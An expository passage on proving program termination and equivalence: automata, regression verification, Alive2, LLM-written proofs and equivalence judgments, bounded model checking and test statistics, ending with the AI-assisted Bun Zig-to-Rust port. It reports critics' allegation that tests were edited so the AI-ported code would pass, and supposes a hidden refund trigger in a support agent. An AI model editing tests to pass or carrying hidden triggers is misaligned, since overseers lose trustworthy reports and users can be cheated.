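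Only the non-termination verdicts required a certificate as evidence. UAutomizer accepted certificates for only 41.4% of the programs that GPT-5 correctly identified as non-terminating, and for 40.7% of those correctly identified by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the rejected certificates were correctly formatted graphs that didn't describe a valid infinite run.

The certificate format may explain part of the gap. The researchers also asked models for a formula describing exactly which inputs make a program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares, its formulas were correct in 77% of attempts. However, these programs were easier than the full set because the researchers chose ones with at most two unknown inputs.

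Sultan and colleagues caution that their comparison with SV-COMP tools isn't exact. The models had different computing resources from the tools, and the study used only one certificate checker, while the competition uses several. The public benchmark programs might also have been in the models' training data. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming functions and variables didn't affect them.

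Li and colleagues used newer models to find proofs of termination. Their system, RAINFALL, prompts a model to add a ranking function to a program, along with assertions that the function's value falls on every pass and isn't negative when a pass begins. This turns termination, a liveness property, into a safety property that UAutomizer can check. If the check fails, the system sends the reason back to the model for another try, with at most six attempts in total.

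The paper illustrates two possible errors with the two-phase loop. A model might change `x := x − y` to `x := x − 1`, which makes x a valid ranking function for the wrong program. RAINFALL therefore first checks that the original code is unchanged. A model might also propose the pair $(-y,\ x-2)$, but at x = 1 and y = 1 both measures are negative even though the loop runs again. Given this counterexample, the model can correct the pair to $(-y,\ x)$.

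With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, compared with 311 for PROTON and 283 for UAutomizer alone. On a subset of 170 programs, it proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. Some of DeepSeek's failures came from the checker. UAutomizer couldn't confirm three of its valid ranking functions within a minute, but confirmed all three when it had ten minutes.

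Every program in this test has a single loop and is known to terminate, so the results don't show how well the method would work on large programs or on programs that might run forever. The models may also have seen some of the programs in training, which could make the success rate higher than it would be on new code. The proofs are valid regardless of where the ranking function came from.

Other researchers train a neural network to be the ranking function itself. Li and colleagues describe methods that train the network on recorded runs so that its output falls from each state to the next. A solver then checks whether the output falls in every possible state, and only this check can prove that the program terminates. Such networks are commonly built from units that compute $\max(w, 0)$, where $w$ is a linear function of the inputs. A single unit can represent the measure $\max(1-y, 0)$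 from the two-phase loop.

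## Proving that two programs are equivalent

A ranking function proves that a single program terminates, but proving that two programs are equivalent requires a certificate that links the states of one to the states of the other. For the simplest machines, an algorithm always finds either such a certificate or an input on which the machines differ.

### Finite automata

A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. It has finitely many states. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. It accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Two automata are equivalent if they accept the same sequences.

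Suppose the shop wants to check its rule of at most one refund by scanning logs in which every event is a lookup or a refund. Automaton A counts refunds using states 0, 1 and 2, where 2 means "two or more". It accepts in states 0 and 1. A colleague writes automaton B, which tracks only whether the latest event was a refund. It starts in state N, moves to R after a refund and returns to N after a lookup. A refund in state R takes it to D, which it never leaves. B accepts in N and R.

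To compare them, we run both on the same log and record the pair of states they are in. This is the *product construction*:

| Pair (A, B) | After a lookup | After a refund |
|---|---|---|
| (0, N) | (0, N) | (1, R) |
| (1, R) | (1, N) | (2, D) |
| (1, N) | (1, N) | (2, R) |

In the pair (2, R), A rejects and B accepts, so the automata are not equivalent. Retracing the steps gives the log "refund, lookup, refund". B misses the second refund because a lookup comes between the two refunds.

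The colleague repairs B by adding a fourth state S, which means "one refund so far, but not as the latest event". A lookup now takes B from R to S, another lookup leaves it in S, and a refund in S leads to D. The reachable pairs are (0, N), (1, R), (1, S) and (2, D). A and B agree in all of them, so they are equivalent, although A has three states and B has four. The list of pairs is a certificate. We can check it by confirming that it contains the starting pair, that every event leads from a listed pair to a listed pair, and that A and B agree in every listed pair. Such a list is a bisimulation, like the links that prove two infinite sequences equal.

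Two deterministic finite automata with $m$ and $n$ states have at most $mn$ pairs of states, so a search that visits each pair at most once always ends. If the automata are not equivalent, some sequence of fewer than $mn$ symbols is accepted by one and rejected by the other.

### Choices, stacks and weights

The product construction works because each automaton is in exactly one state at a time. A *nondeterministic* automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a sequence if some series of choices ends in an accepting state. To check that it rejects a sequence, we have to track the set of states it could be in, and $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets. For example, 21 states are enough to accept the logs whose twentieth event from the end is a refund, because the automaton can choose at any refund to start counting the remaining events. A deterministic automaton needs a different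 state for each pattern of refunds in the last 20 events, which is more than a million states. Equivalence of nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete, like the size-change test for termination.

A *deterministic pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with a stack, and it never has a choice of moves. The product of two such machines has two stacks, which is enough to represent a Turing machine's tape, so we can't simply search the product. Whether equivalence was decidable remained open for about thirty years, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is. The result can be seen as two searches running side by side. One search tries longer and longer sequences until it finds one on which the machines differ. The other looks for a proof of equivalence in a formal system that, as Sénizergues showed, contains a finite proof for every equivalent pair, so one of the two searches must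 succeed. The best known upper bounds on the time required are far above exponential.

Nondeterministic pushdown automata recognise exactly the languages that context-free grammars generate, and a reduction from the Post correspondence problem shows that equivalence of such grammars is undecidable. Equivalence is decidable for finite automata with either a stack or nondeterminism, but not for those with both.

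A *weighted automaton* gives each sequence a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. If the weights are ordinary fractions, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path for a sequence and adds the results. These automata can also be nondeterministic, but their equivalence can be decided in polynomial time by using linear algebra to check whether the difference between their values is always 0. Two such automata with $m$ and $n$ states are equivalent if they agree on all sequences shorter than $m + n$.

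Equivalence becomes undecidable in a different number system, where the automaton adds the weights along each path and takes the smallest total, as a route planner does. Daniel Krob proved this in the early 1990s. The argument from linear algebra fails because no operation undoes taking a minimum in the way that subtraction undoes addition.

| Machine | Feature | Deciding equivalence |
|---|---|---|
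| Deterministic finite automaton | one state at a time | polynomial time |
| Nondeterministic finite automaton | choices | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | a stack | decidable, no practical bound known |
| Context-free grammar | a stack and choices | undecidable |
| Weighted automaton over fractions | choices, with subtraction | polynomial time |
| Weighted automaton with minimum and plus | choices, without subtraction | undecidable |

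### Circuits and symbolic execution

Two functions on 64-bit numbers are finite machines, but they have too many pairs of states for any computer to check one by one. Tools therefore use formulas that each describe many states at once.

Chip designers compare two circuits by combining them into a third, which feeds the same inputs to both and outputs 1 if any pair of corresponding outputs differs. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for an input that makes the combined circuit output 1. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent.

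The same method works for code without loops. Here are two ways to average two 8-bit numbers, rounding down:

```
(a + b) / 2
(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)
```

The second line adds the bits that a and b share to half of the bits in which they differ. For a = 200 and b = 100, it returns 150, but the first line returns 22 because the sum, 300, doesn't fit in 8 bits and wraps around to 44. A solver would find such a pair almost immediately. If we allow only numbers below 128, the solver would prove that the two lines agree. Solvers usually finish without trying every input, but they can take exponential time, and circuits that multiply are especially hard for them.

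*Symbolic execution* produces such formulas from a program by running it on symbols instead of numbers. After `y := x + 1`, the tool records y as the expression x + 1. At a branch it follows both sides, so the result is a list of cases, each with the condition for reaching it and a formula for the output. The tool can unroll a loop with a fixed number of passes into straight-line code. If the number of passes depends on the input and has no limit, the list of cases never ends, and we need an invariant instead.

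### Two loops and the invariant that links them

These programs both add the numbers from 1 to n, where n is a whole number that is not negative. P counts up and Q counts down:

```
P:  s := 0;  i := 1
    while i ≤ n:  s := s + i;  i := i + 1
    return s

Q:  t := 0;  j := n
    while j > 0:  t := t + j;  j := j − 1
    return t
```

A *product program* carries out both in one run, here by making one pass of P and one pass of Q in turn. A *relational invariant* is a statement about the variables of both programs that holds after every such double pass. For n = 4, the run looks like this:

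| Passes | i | s | j | t | t − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The sums differ along the way, so "s = t" is not an invariant. This is:

$$i + j = n + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad t - s = (i-1)\,j.$$

It holds at the start, where $i = 1$, $j = n$ and both sums are 0. Suppose it holds before a double pass. The pass raises $i$ by 1 and lowers $j$ by 1, so $i + j$ doesn't change. It also adds $j$ to $t$ and $i$ to $s$, so the new difference between the sums is

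$$(i-1)\,j + j - i = i\,(j-1),$$

which is the required product for the new values of $i$ and $j$. Because $i + j = n + 1$, the condition $i \le n$ holds exactly when $j > 0$, so the loops stop after the same number of passes. At that point $j = 0$, so $t - s = 0$ and the programs return the same result.

The proof never uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$ for the sum. A relational invariant only has to describe how two programs differ, which is often simpler than describing what they compute.

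As with termination, the proof applies to mathematical integers. If the variables are unsigned 32-bit integers, the programs behave differently on exactly one input, the largest value, 4,294,967,295. No unsigned 32-bit integer exceeds it, so i wraps around to 0 and P runs forever, while Q stops.

The programs also need a suitable alignment. If a compiler rewrites Q to handle two numbers per pass, the product program should match two passes of P with one of Q. Finding the alignment and the invariant is the hard part. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools that automate the search, including LLREVE, which uses a solver to search for the invariant.

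### Comparing a program with its previous version

The two programs are often successive versions of the same code. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, argue that comparing two versions can be easier than verifying either one, although both problems are undecidable. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The problem also splits into smaller ones, and an automatic invariant is enough for most loops and recursive functions in practice.

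Strichman's *Regression Verification* explains how to split the problem into pairs of functions, one from the old version and one from the new. Once the tool has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces calls to either function with the same *uninterpreted function*, a symbol constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs, so it doesn't have to analyze those functions again. Strichman and Veitsman (2016), in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, therefore claim that the amount of computation needed depends on how much the versions differ in meaning, not on their size.

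The tool may replace a recursive function's calls to itself with U. Suppose the old version of factorial returns `n * f(n − 1)` for n above 1, and the new one returns `g(n − 1) * n`. After replacing both calls with U, the tool only has to prove that n · U(n − 1) equals U(n − 1) · n.

This proof establishes *partial equivalence*, meaning the versions agree whenever both halt. If a programmer adds a line to g that calls g(n) and throws away the result, the proof still succeeds, although g now never returns. The method can also raise false alarms. If the old code calls `abs(x)` and the new code calls `abs(−x)`, the results are equal, but the tool can't prove this because U(x) and U(−x) might differ.

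Even partial equivalence is too strict when a programmer fixes a bug, because the old and new versions are supposed to differ. Charalambous and colleagues consider a function that should shrink a box by 2 in width and height, but whose old version didn't shrink the height. The fix doesn't affect a caller that reads only the width. They therefore aim for *conditional equivalence*, which requires the versions to agree only where the old one was already correct, and only on the part of the result that matters to callers.

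A tool by Charalambous and colleagues uses a language model to generate a contract, a short statement of what the old function guarantees, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2". A verifier confirms that the old code satisfies the contract and then compares the new code with the contract. An incorrect contract fails the first check. On a C version of EqBench, an older set of program pairs, the team reports no false proofs of equivalence, and the tool found nine pairs that the benchmark wrongly labels equivalent. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions halt, so a fix that introduces an endless loop can still pass.

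### Checking each run of a compiler

A proof that a compiler never makes a mistake would have to cover every program it might receive. *Translation validation* instead checks each run of the compiler by comparing the input program with the output program. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose this approach in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* because they considered it infeasible to automatically verify the code that performs memory optimisations.

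Their work extends Alive2, a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses for C and rustc uses for Rust. LLVM turns source code into an intermediate language and optimises it there. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that Alive2 takes a function before and after optimisation and either proves that the optimised version refines the original or produces inputs for which it doesn't. It translates the question into a formula for an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic and arrays.

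Alive2 checks refinement because compilers may change what a program does in permitted ways. For example, C does not define the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so a compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with `true`. When x is that integer, the original program could do anything, while the optimised one always evaluates the test as true. The optimised version therefore refines the original but is not equivalent to it, and replacing `true` with `x + 1 > x` would be an error.

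Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. Some disagreements came from the definition of the intermediate language rather than from the compiler, and the work led to eight patches to LLVM's reference manual. With the more precise model of memory, Lee and colleagues found another 21 bugs, 10 of which had been fixed by publication.

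Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a limit. If the limit is 8 passes, it will accept an optimisation that first goes wrong on the ninth. It is therefore unsound for functions with longer loops, which its designers accepted to keep it fully automatic and largely free of false alarms. Alive2 also doesn't support optimisations that span several functions, and it can report spurious counterexamples for them.

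### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can give an opinion on whether any two programs are equivalent, even if they contain loops that no tool can handle. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such opinions are right. It has six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs, for a total of 2,400 pairs, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, 17 models received both programs and a definition of equivalence suited to the category, and had to answer yes or no.

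| Language | How the equivalent pairs differ | Average accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | a compiler removed code that has no effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| CUDA (for GPUs) | a compiler scheduled the same computation differently | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | a search program found another sequence of instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python | two people solved the same contest problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
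| Python | a tool renamed the variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python | different solutions, with renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% |

The inequivalent pairs came from similar sources. In C, the researchers removed code that does have an effect, and in Python they paired an accepted contest solution with a rejected one. The labels vary in reliability. A formal verifier confirmed the equivalent assembly pairs, but accepted contest solutions have only passed the contest's tests, and Li and colleagues warn that some may contain bugs.

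These scores are from early 2025, when o3-mini was the best of the 17 models at 78.0% overall. On CUDA pairs, it correctly identified 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, because it tended to call programs different if they looked different. It could also miss small changes that mattered. It correctly judged one CUDA pair equivalent, but still called the programs equivalent after the researchers introduced a bug by removing a line that makes threads wait for each other.

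*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on human-written solutions in C++, Java and Python. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini correctly classified 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of non-equivalent pairs. Mistral-7B answered "equivalent" almost every time, so it scored 100% on equivalent pairs and at most 3% on non-equivalent pairs. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be about 50%, the same as random guessing.

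Newer models do much better on single pairs but lose accuracy as programs grow. *CodeWalk* (2026) chains several pairs together, so that two long programs are equivalent only if they match at every stage. With one pair, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 98.8% of the time and Kimi K3 95.3%. With ten pairs, their accuracy fell to 72.3% and 73.3%. Both models still spotted nearly all the differences but recognised only about half of the equivalent programs. Recognising equivalence requires a model to judge that all ten stages match, while a single mismatched stage is enough to show a difference.

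Training can help with some kinds of program pairs. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a model trained on formally verified equivalences between Haskell programs. The model improved considerably on EquiBench's contest solutions and renamed variables, but little or not at all on the C, CUDA and assembly pairs.

### Proofs for machine-written code

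Language models are more useful here for writing proofs, because a proof assistant can reject any proof that is wrong. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) applies this approach to translations from C to Rust, a language that prevents many of C's memory errors. Its tool, R2C2, compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language because C and Rust have no common formal definition. An AI agent then writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The proof covers runs of any length, including endless ones.

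In a test on a language model's Rust translations of 519 C programs, which averaged 13 lines, R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, gave counterexamples for 26 and failed on 7. Only 3 of the counterexamples were real errors. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. For a string of $2^{32} + 3$ characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program copies three characters, while the Rust version tries to process the whole string and crashes. The other 23 were false alarms, in which the original C program had undefined behaviour but its compiled form did not.

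An earlier tool, VERT, which unrolls loops up to 14 times, accepted 158 of the same translations. It also reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, all of them false alarms. R2C2's proofs took more effort, averaging 23 minutes and $2.91 per translation. For two functions from a 312-line image library, the agent took 12.6 and 7 hours. Kim and colleagues also had to decide by hand which inputs count as valid for each program, and a mistake there would weaken the theorem. *Heimdall* (2026) also uses formal equivalence as the test of success, for Rust translations of eBPF programs, which run inside an operating system.

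Companies also use language models to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that thousands of threads run at once to train and operate neural networks. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, compare an optimised kernel with a simple reference by symbolic execution. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For two inputs, the reference computes the left side of this equation, and a faster version computes the right side, with $M$ as the larger input:

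$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}} = \frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}.$$

The sides are equal because the factor $e^{-M}$ cancels. Their tool, Volta, derives such expressions from the code and decides whether they are equal.

Threads can run in many orders, but Volta needs to try only one. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if this order has no *data race*, in which one thread writes to memory that another is using with no coordination between them, every other order gives the same result. Volta rejected three kernels from a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial because of data races. It took about 46 seconds to prove that a convolution kernel optimised by a language model over 13 rounds matched its reference. Proving the same for matrix multiplications written by Claude Code took 42 to 53 seconds for each of the three.

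Volta's equivalence checking is sound and complete for a restricted class of kernels. The sizes of all the data and the number of threads must be known in advance, and the data can't affect which branch a thread takes. Equivalence is undecidable in general, but these restrictions make it tractable, and many efficient kernels already meet them.

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have agents write equivalence proofs in Lean instead. With the GLM 5.3 model, their system verified 10 of 12 basic kernels in NVIDIA's low-level language, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it verified all five kernels that combine several operations. It rejected all 42 kernels into which the researchers had inserted an error. It also verified nine of ten kernels from open-source libraries, after small adaptations that slightly changed the meaning of most of the kernels, such as reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits. The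 tenth failed because LARK accepts only kernels without data races, and this one had a race, though a harmless one, since the kernel discarded the value it read.

The same approach can compare whole models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) reports proofs that two implementations of a language model compute the same function. The proofs took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

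Volta and LARK both assume exact arithmetic, because almost every optimisation changes the rounding. The two softmax formulas always give the same result in exact arithmetic, but with 32-bit floating-point numbers, an input of 1,000 makes $e^{x_1}$ overflow to infinity, and the reference returns "not a number" while the faster version works. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) therefore uses Lean to prove equivalence over floating-point values for a range of basic neural-network kernels, under explicit assumptions. It also found errors in machine-written kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and verification with exact arithmetic.

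## Bounded checking and testing

The undecidability proofs by Turing and Rice assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. A real computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a 32-bit floating-point number has at most $2^{32}$ possible values. Halting and equivalence are both decidable for machines with a fixed amount of memory, so one could argue that the undecidability theorems don't matter in practice.

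### The cost of a finite search

A problem can be decidable and still be impractical to solve, because "decidable" only means that some procedure eventually finishes. A function of two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. A million computers would still need about $10^{16}$ years.

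Limiting numbers to a fixed size can make a proof harder. A one-line argument using a ranking function proves that Euclid's algorithm stops for whole numbers of any size, but checking every pair of 64-bit numbers would take $10^{22}$ years. Verifiers therefore often reason about numbers of unlimited size and check for overflow separately.

Most safety questions about a finite system can be reduced to *reachability*, the question of whether the system can get from its starting state to a bad one. Given a list of all the states and the steps between them, a simple search can answer this in time proportional to the length of the list. But programs and circuits describe their states compactly, so adding one bit of memory doubles the number of states while barely lengthening the description.

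For compactly described systems, reachability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. Walter Savitch published a method in 1970 that solves reachability within this memory limit. A path of at most $2^k$ steps from state $s$ to state $t$ exists exactly when there is a midpoint $m$ with a path of at most $2^{k-1}$ steps from $s$ to $m$ and another from $m$ to $t$. The method tries every possible midpoint and splits each half in the same way, reusing the memory from one half for the other. For a system with 100 bits of state, the method needs only a few kilobytes, but it may have to try $2^{100}$ midpoints at each of 100 levels of splitting.

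Reachability is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. If a program runs in a modest amount of memory, a short formula can describe each of its steps, because a step changes only a few bits. The program is therefore a compactly described system, and it answers yes exactly when that system reaches a state that outputs yes. A fast general method for reachability would thus solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including equivalence of nondeterministic automata. Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist, but few researchers expect one.

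### Bounded model checking

Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu proposed a more modest question in 1999: can the system reach a bad state within $k$ steps? Their method, *bounded model checking*, makes a copy of the system's variables for each moment from 0 to $k$ and builds the formula

$$\mathit{Init}(s_0)\land \mathit{Step}(s_0,s_1)\land\dots\land \mathit{Step}(s_{k-1},s_k)\land\bigl(\mathit{Bad}(s_0)\lor\dots\lor \mathit{Bad}(s_k)\bigr).$$

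A SAT or SMT solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a run that begins in a starting state, follows the system's rules and reaches a bad state.

Suppose the shop's payment program keeps a list of consecutive timeouts, with room for ten entries:

```
n := 0
loop:
    read r                        (1 = timeout, 0 = answer)
    if r = 1: n := n + 1  else: n := 0
    assert n ≤ 10
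```

With k = 10, the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, because n can rise by at most 1 on each pass, so the tool reports no violation within 10 steps. With k = 11, the solver finds a solution in which r is 1 on every pass, and the tool reports the violation along with these eleven timeouts. The report for k = 10 was true, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the program is safe.

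The solver is much better than random testing at finding this fault. If each request independently has a 1% chance of timing out, the chance that eleven given requests all time out is $10^{-22}$. The solver doesn't depend on this probability because it works backwards from the assertion to the inputs that break it.

### When a bounded result is a full proof

A programmer might repair the loop by setting n back to 0 on the eleventh timeout in a row. Then n can only take the values 0 to 10, and it can reach each of them within 10 steps. A check with k = 10 now covers every reachable state, so finding no violation within 10 steps proves that the repaired program never violates the assertion. A number of steps large enough to expose every possible violation is called a *completeness threshold*.

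The tool gives the same report for k = 10 on both versions of the loop, so the proof also needs an argument that 10 is a threshold. A solver can often provide one by checking whether any run makes $k+1$ steps without repeating a state. If no run does, the system can reach every reachable state within $k$ steps, since cutting the repetition out of a longer run gives a shorter route to the same state. This doesn't help with a 64-bit counter that goes up by 1 at each step, because it takes $2^{64}-1$ steps to reach its last value.

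Program loops allow a simpler check. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, can unroll a loop $k$ times and then determine whether any run would enter it again. A loop over a list of 16 entries never runs a 17th time, so unrolling it with $k = 16$ covers every run.

*K-induction*, which Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck proposed in 2000, can prove a property without a completeness threshold. It has two parts:

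1. The first $k$ states of every run are good.
2. Any $k$ good states in a row, whether or not the program can reach them, lead only to another good state.

Together they imply that the program never reaches a bad state. For k = 1 this is ordinary induction, as with the invariants in earlier proofs. Larger values can succeed where k = 1 fails. For example, suppose a program starts with a = 1 and b = 2, swaps them forever, and must never have a = 5. With k = 1 the second part fails, because the state a = 1, b = 5 is good but leads to a = 5. With k = 2 it succeeds, because if neither of two consecutive states has a = 5, then neither variable is 5, so the next swap can't produce a bad state.

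No k is large enough for k-induction to prove that x is never 0 in a loop that starts with x = 7 and repeatedly subtracts 2. The inductive step also considers states the program can't reach, such as the sequence 2k, 2k − 2, …, 4, 2, whose k states all satisfy the property but lead to 0. Adding the invariant "x is odd" makes ordinary induction work. For finite systems, we can instead require the k states to be all different, which guarantees that some k is large enough. With 64-bit numbers, this loop would need k = $2^{63}$.

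### Step limits and timeouts

A developer can guarantee termination without proving that the original program halts, by running it in a wrapper for at most N steps. If the program hasn't finished by then, the wrapper stops it and returns "stopped at the limit". Agent frameworks offer similar limits on model calls.

The wrapped program computes a different function from the original because it can also stop at the limit, and someone has to decide when that outcome is acceptable. The support agent's specification requires every run to end with reply or escalate, so a run that stops at the limit breaks this rule unless the wrapper then escalates the case. Where the run stops also matters. If the agent has sent a refund but hasn't yet recorded it, a second attempt may pay the customer again, whereas the endless run would have paid only once.

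Limits also make speed part of a program's behaviour. With a limit of one minute, a fast sorting program and a very slow one are no longer equivalent, because only the fast one returns a sorted list. Whether a program finishes within a limit set in seconds depends on how busy the computer is, so the same input may succeed in one test and time out in the next. Limiting the number of steps instead avoids this for deterministic programs.

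A run stopped at the limit might have finished soon after, or never. If we have a ranking function, we can set the limit high enough that it never stops a run. For example, a limit of 11 passes is enough for a loop whose ranking function starts at 10. Without a ranking function, developers have to set the limit from experience and investigate the runs that reach it.

### How much a clean test run proves

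Testing can put an upper bound on how often a program fails, though it can't show that the program never fails. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of its uses, and we run $n$ independent tests chosen in the same way as those uses. The chance that every test passes is $(1-p)^n$. If $p = 3/n$, this is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. So if all $n$ tests pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

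For 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.1%, which means that a program with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what we believed before testing. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, we would need three million passes.

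If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. A programmer who fixes the fault and repeats the same tests can't claim a bound of 0.1%, because the fix was made to pass those tests. To claim that, the programmer has to run 3,000 new tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that use resembles testing. The list of timeouts shows how this assumption can fail. Eleven timeouts in a row are almost impossible if each occurs independently, but if the payment service is down for ten minutes, every request times out. However many tests we run while the service is working, we learn almost nothing about what happens when it is down.

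Rare triggers are a problem for the same reason. The two loops that add the numbers from 1 to n behave differently on one 32-bit input, 4,294,967,295. The chance that 3,000 random tests include it is less than one in a million. The fault still matters because users don't choose inputs at random. Programmers often pass the largest possible value to mean "no limit", and an attacker who knows about the fault can send that value every time. Other triggers depend on time. A 32-bit millisecond counter wraps around after 49.7 days, so a test that runs for an hour after each restart will never reach that point.

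A developer could also hide a trigger deliberately, for instance by making the support agent pay any refund if the message contains a certain string of 20 letters. There are about $2\times10^{28}$ such strings, so random tests would almost certainly miss the right one. A bounded model checker may find it easily, because the code compares the message with the secret string and that comparison becomes part of the formula.

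### The Bun port

The 2026 translation of Bun from Zig to Rust shows how far tests can support a claim that two programs behave alike. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account isn't independent.

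Sumner aimed for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and relied on tests and review to check it. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

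At least two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change solely to find faults, without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but released a block of memory while another library was still using it. Sumner also read much of the Zig and Rust code side by side.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics alleged some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass, but it gives no examples. Keeping every test doesn't rule this out, since someone could have edited what a test expects. There can also be good reasons to edit a test. Sumner describes one that gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The whole suite later passed, so someone must have changed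 either the test or the program.

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but had a different meaning. Sumner explains four of them:

| Cause | Effect | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Rust removes a debugging check from release builds, along with the action inside it | live reloading broke for some React projects | only in release builds |
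| A Rust function rejects a stray last byte that the Zig code ignored | Bun crashed when reading text | UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes after its opening mark |
| A placeholder value of 64 stood in for 2,048 | the limit on stored long filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed | very large projects |
| Rust processed colour codes after inserting a package's name instead of before | `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` | package names displayed as links |

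The filename limit is like the loop that fails at step 11, except that the failure occurs at a much larger number. A test with 270,000 long filenames would have passed, but some real projects had more than that.

The 60,624 tests don't justify the failure rate of at most about 1 in 20,000 that the rule of three would give. Programmers wrote the tests to cover Bun's features and past bugs, so they aren't a random sample of how people use it. Claude also kept changing the code until every test passed. Passing the suite was good evidence that the port was close to the original, but it couldn't measure how many differences remained.

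The 19 regressions in Bun's Rust rewrite show that passing even a suite with more than a million checks does not guarantee that a program works, though 19 is few for a program of this size. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely therefore goes too far in advising teams that want to copy the approach to have an extremely robust test suite, "so when the test suite passes, you know it works".

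Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) found the version number 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code, when the latest ordinary release of Bun was still 1.3.14, which supports the claim that Anthropic had switched. This real use tested Bun on a great many runs, but they all came from one application, so they provide little evidence about functions that Claude Code doesn't use.

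The first stable release with the Rust code followed on 20 August. The notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published two weeks later, label at least 14 of the fixed faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a timeout of four seconds or less could end too early, and a text conversion that used to work on a list containing itself now caused an error. We can't count these as translation errors, because *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced many new features in the same release, and the later notes don't give the cause of each regression.

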